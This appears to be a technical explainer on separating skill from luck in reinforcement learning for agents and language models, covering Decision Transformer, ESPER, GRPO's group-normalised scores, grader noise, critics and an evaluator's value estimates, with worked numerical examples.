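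Decision Transformer trains an agent on recorded runs, then has it imitate those that reached a chosen return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that this can fail however much data the method has. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, and a gamble sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Among the recorded runs with a return of 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third gambled. A model given a target return of 1 copies these proportions, so its average return is 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or about −0.17.

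ESPER, a method for training agents on recorded runs, groups the runs by how the agent behaved and labels each run with its group's average return. To keep luck out of the grouping, ESPER trains it so that knowing a run's group doesn't help another network predict what the environment will do next. The same gamble therefore gets the same label whether it wins or loses. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. Agents that aimed directly for high returns scored 0.80 and 0.57.

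Training a language model to copy its successful runs can improve it. Suppose the model has two ways of doing a task, which succeed 70% and 60% of the time, and uses them equally often. The better way accounts for 54% of its successes, so a model trained only on those successes will use it slightly more often. Copying successes is riskier when some failures do more harm than others. If the 70% method sometimes destroys a database and the 60% method fails harmlessly, training still shifts the model towards the 70% method, because the training data excludes the runs that destroyed a database.

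Pan and Schölkopf tested whether estimating luck explicitly helps an agent learn. They trained agents on five simplified Atari games, some of which involve chance. Adding a luck term to the method improved results in the games with chance and made little difference in the others. They had to train a separate model to estimate how likely each next state was, which made the method slower.

*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) reduces the computation this model needs and extends the method to games where the agent can't see the full state of the game. Across 47 Atari games, the method performed about as well as Rainbow, an older method, while using a tenth of the data.

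### Several runs of one prompt

Developers of language models often use a simpler method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and each run's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (*SAPO*, 2026). Training then makes the tokens in runs with positive scores more likely and those in runs with negative scores less likely.

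Subtracting the group's average adjusts the score for the difficulty of the prompt. If a model solves an easy task in 90% of runs and a hard one in 20%, a success counts for 0.1 on the easy task and 0.8 on the hard one, before the division. The average estimates the starting value *V*(*s*<sub>0</sub>). Subtracting it from the return leaves the sum of the advantages and the luck terms, so a run can still score well through luck.

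The estimate is also rough because it comes from only a few runs, a problem *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026) points out. If the model solves a task 70% of the time, the average of eight runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

Luck can enter the score through grading errors. Suppose all eight runs in a group are correct, but the grader has a 10% chance of rejecting each one. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) calculates that the grader will accept some and reject others 57% of the time. If it rejects exactly one, that run scores −2.47 and the others score +0.35 each, although all eight were equally good.

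Over many groups, this kind of luck mostly averages out. It makes training noisier and slower, but it doesn't systematically favour lucky gambles the way Decision Transformer does. Sakib proves that the average training update is correct up to a constant factor without the division by the standard deviation. Including that division means luck can also change the update's average direction.

Sakib also tested whether giving all the runs in a group the same luck would help, for example by making the same tool fail in each of them. His "luck share" is the fraction of the variance in rewards that the environment explains. Suppose a tool breaks in 20% of runs, and an agent succeeds 80% of the time when the tool works and 30% when it is broken. The agent then succeeds 70% of the time overall, and the variance of its results is 0.21. The tool accounts for 0.04 of that variance, so the luck share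 is 19%. Comparing runs with the same tool failures removes the variance due to the tool.

Sharing luck between runs makes comparing them more precise, but it may not improve training. Sakib gives an example in which sharing luck makes the comparisons 9% less variable but the training updates more than twice as variable. He also trained a 2-billion-parameter model to use office software with faulty tools. With shared faults, its final success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher on average, and it did better with each of three random seeds. But the experiment missed its main preregistered target, which concerned the whole course of training, and sharing grader errors made no clear difference.

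### Credit for single steps

GRPO has another weakness for agents that take many steps. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRPO gives every token in a run the same score, whether or not it helped. Deciding which steps deserve credit for a result is called credit assignment.

Suppose an agent starts a repair with a 60% chance of success and opens the right file, which raises its chance to 75%. The testing server then breaks down, as it does one time in eight. Waiting would give the agent an 80% chance, but it waits only half the time, so its chance is now 40%. This time it gives up. If a success counts as 1,

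0 = 0.60 + 0.15 − 0.35 − 0.40.

The failure combines a good action, bad luck and a bad action. GRPO would penalise all the agent's tokens equally, including those that opened the right file. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) finds that failed runs often contain steps like those in successful runs, and proposes giving them partial credit. Partial credit is sensible if the resemblance is a sign of progress, but successful runs also contain steps that make no difference, such as greeting the customer.

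Another approach is to train a critic, a model that estimates the value of each state. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several critics that score an agent turn by turn, and *VETTA* (2026) estimates separate values for whole responses and for the tokens within them. However, *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a critic as large as the agent takes a lot of memory and can make training unstable, which is why GRPO doesn't use one.

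A critic can locate a loss without separating skill from luck. In the repair example, the agent's chance of success was 60% before it opened the file and 40% after the server broke down. A critic that only compares these values would score the step −0.20, although opening the file had an advantage of +0.15. The scores for that action would average +0.15 over many runs, but removing the luck from a single run requires *Q* as well as *V*.

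*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) compares steps that agents took in similar situations and reduces the influence of results that are probably noise, such as a failure on a task that the agent usually solves. It reports consistent improvements for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But a rare failure can be the behaviour that most needs correcting, such as when an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of 20.

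### When the division goes wrong

These methods depend on probabilities that an evaluator may not know. Suppose she thinks a gamble has a 50% chance of paying 100 when the true chance is 70%. Her correction turns a win into 100 + 50 − 100 = 50 and a loss into 0 + 50 − 0 = 50. The corrected scores never vary, so her estimate looks perfectly precise, but it is 20 points too low. In poker the deck determines the chance of each card, and in a simulated office the evaluator can set how often tools fail. On the open internet, nobody knows how likely a website was to be down at a given moment.

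Poor value estimates do more harm to a verdict on one action than to AIVAT's averages. If an evaluator thinks the gamble is worth only 40, she will put the coin-tossing policy's starting value at 50 and explain the lost gamble as 0 = 50 − 10 − 40, where −10 is for the decision and −40 is for luck. She has then blamed the agent for a good decision. The sum can't reveal her mistake, because *V* and *Q* cancel out of the equation and the figures add up whatever estimates she uses.

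An evaluator could better estimate how much of a single result came from skill and how much from luck by restoring the state before the action and running the agent from there many times. But this can take thousands of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an action that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 65% of the time, she would need about 1,400 runs of each.

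Hidden information raises a different problem, because the same result can count as luck or skill depending on whose knowledge we use. When the reckless doctor gave drug B and cured his patient, the action was worth −450 given what he knew, so the cure, worth 100, included 550 points of luck. For someone who knew that B was the cure, giving it was worth 100, and none of the result was luck. Pan and Schölkopf's later method calculates values from everything the agent has observed. If the agent ignored a warning in the log, the warning still lowers the value of going ahead, so the harm that followed counts less as bad luck and more as a bad decision.
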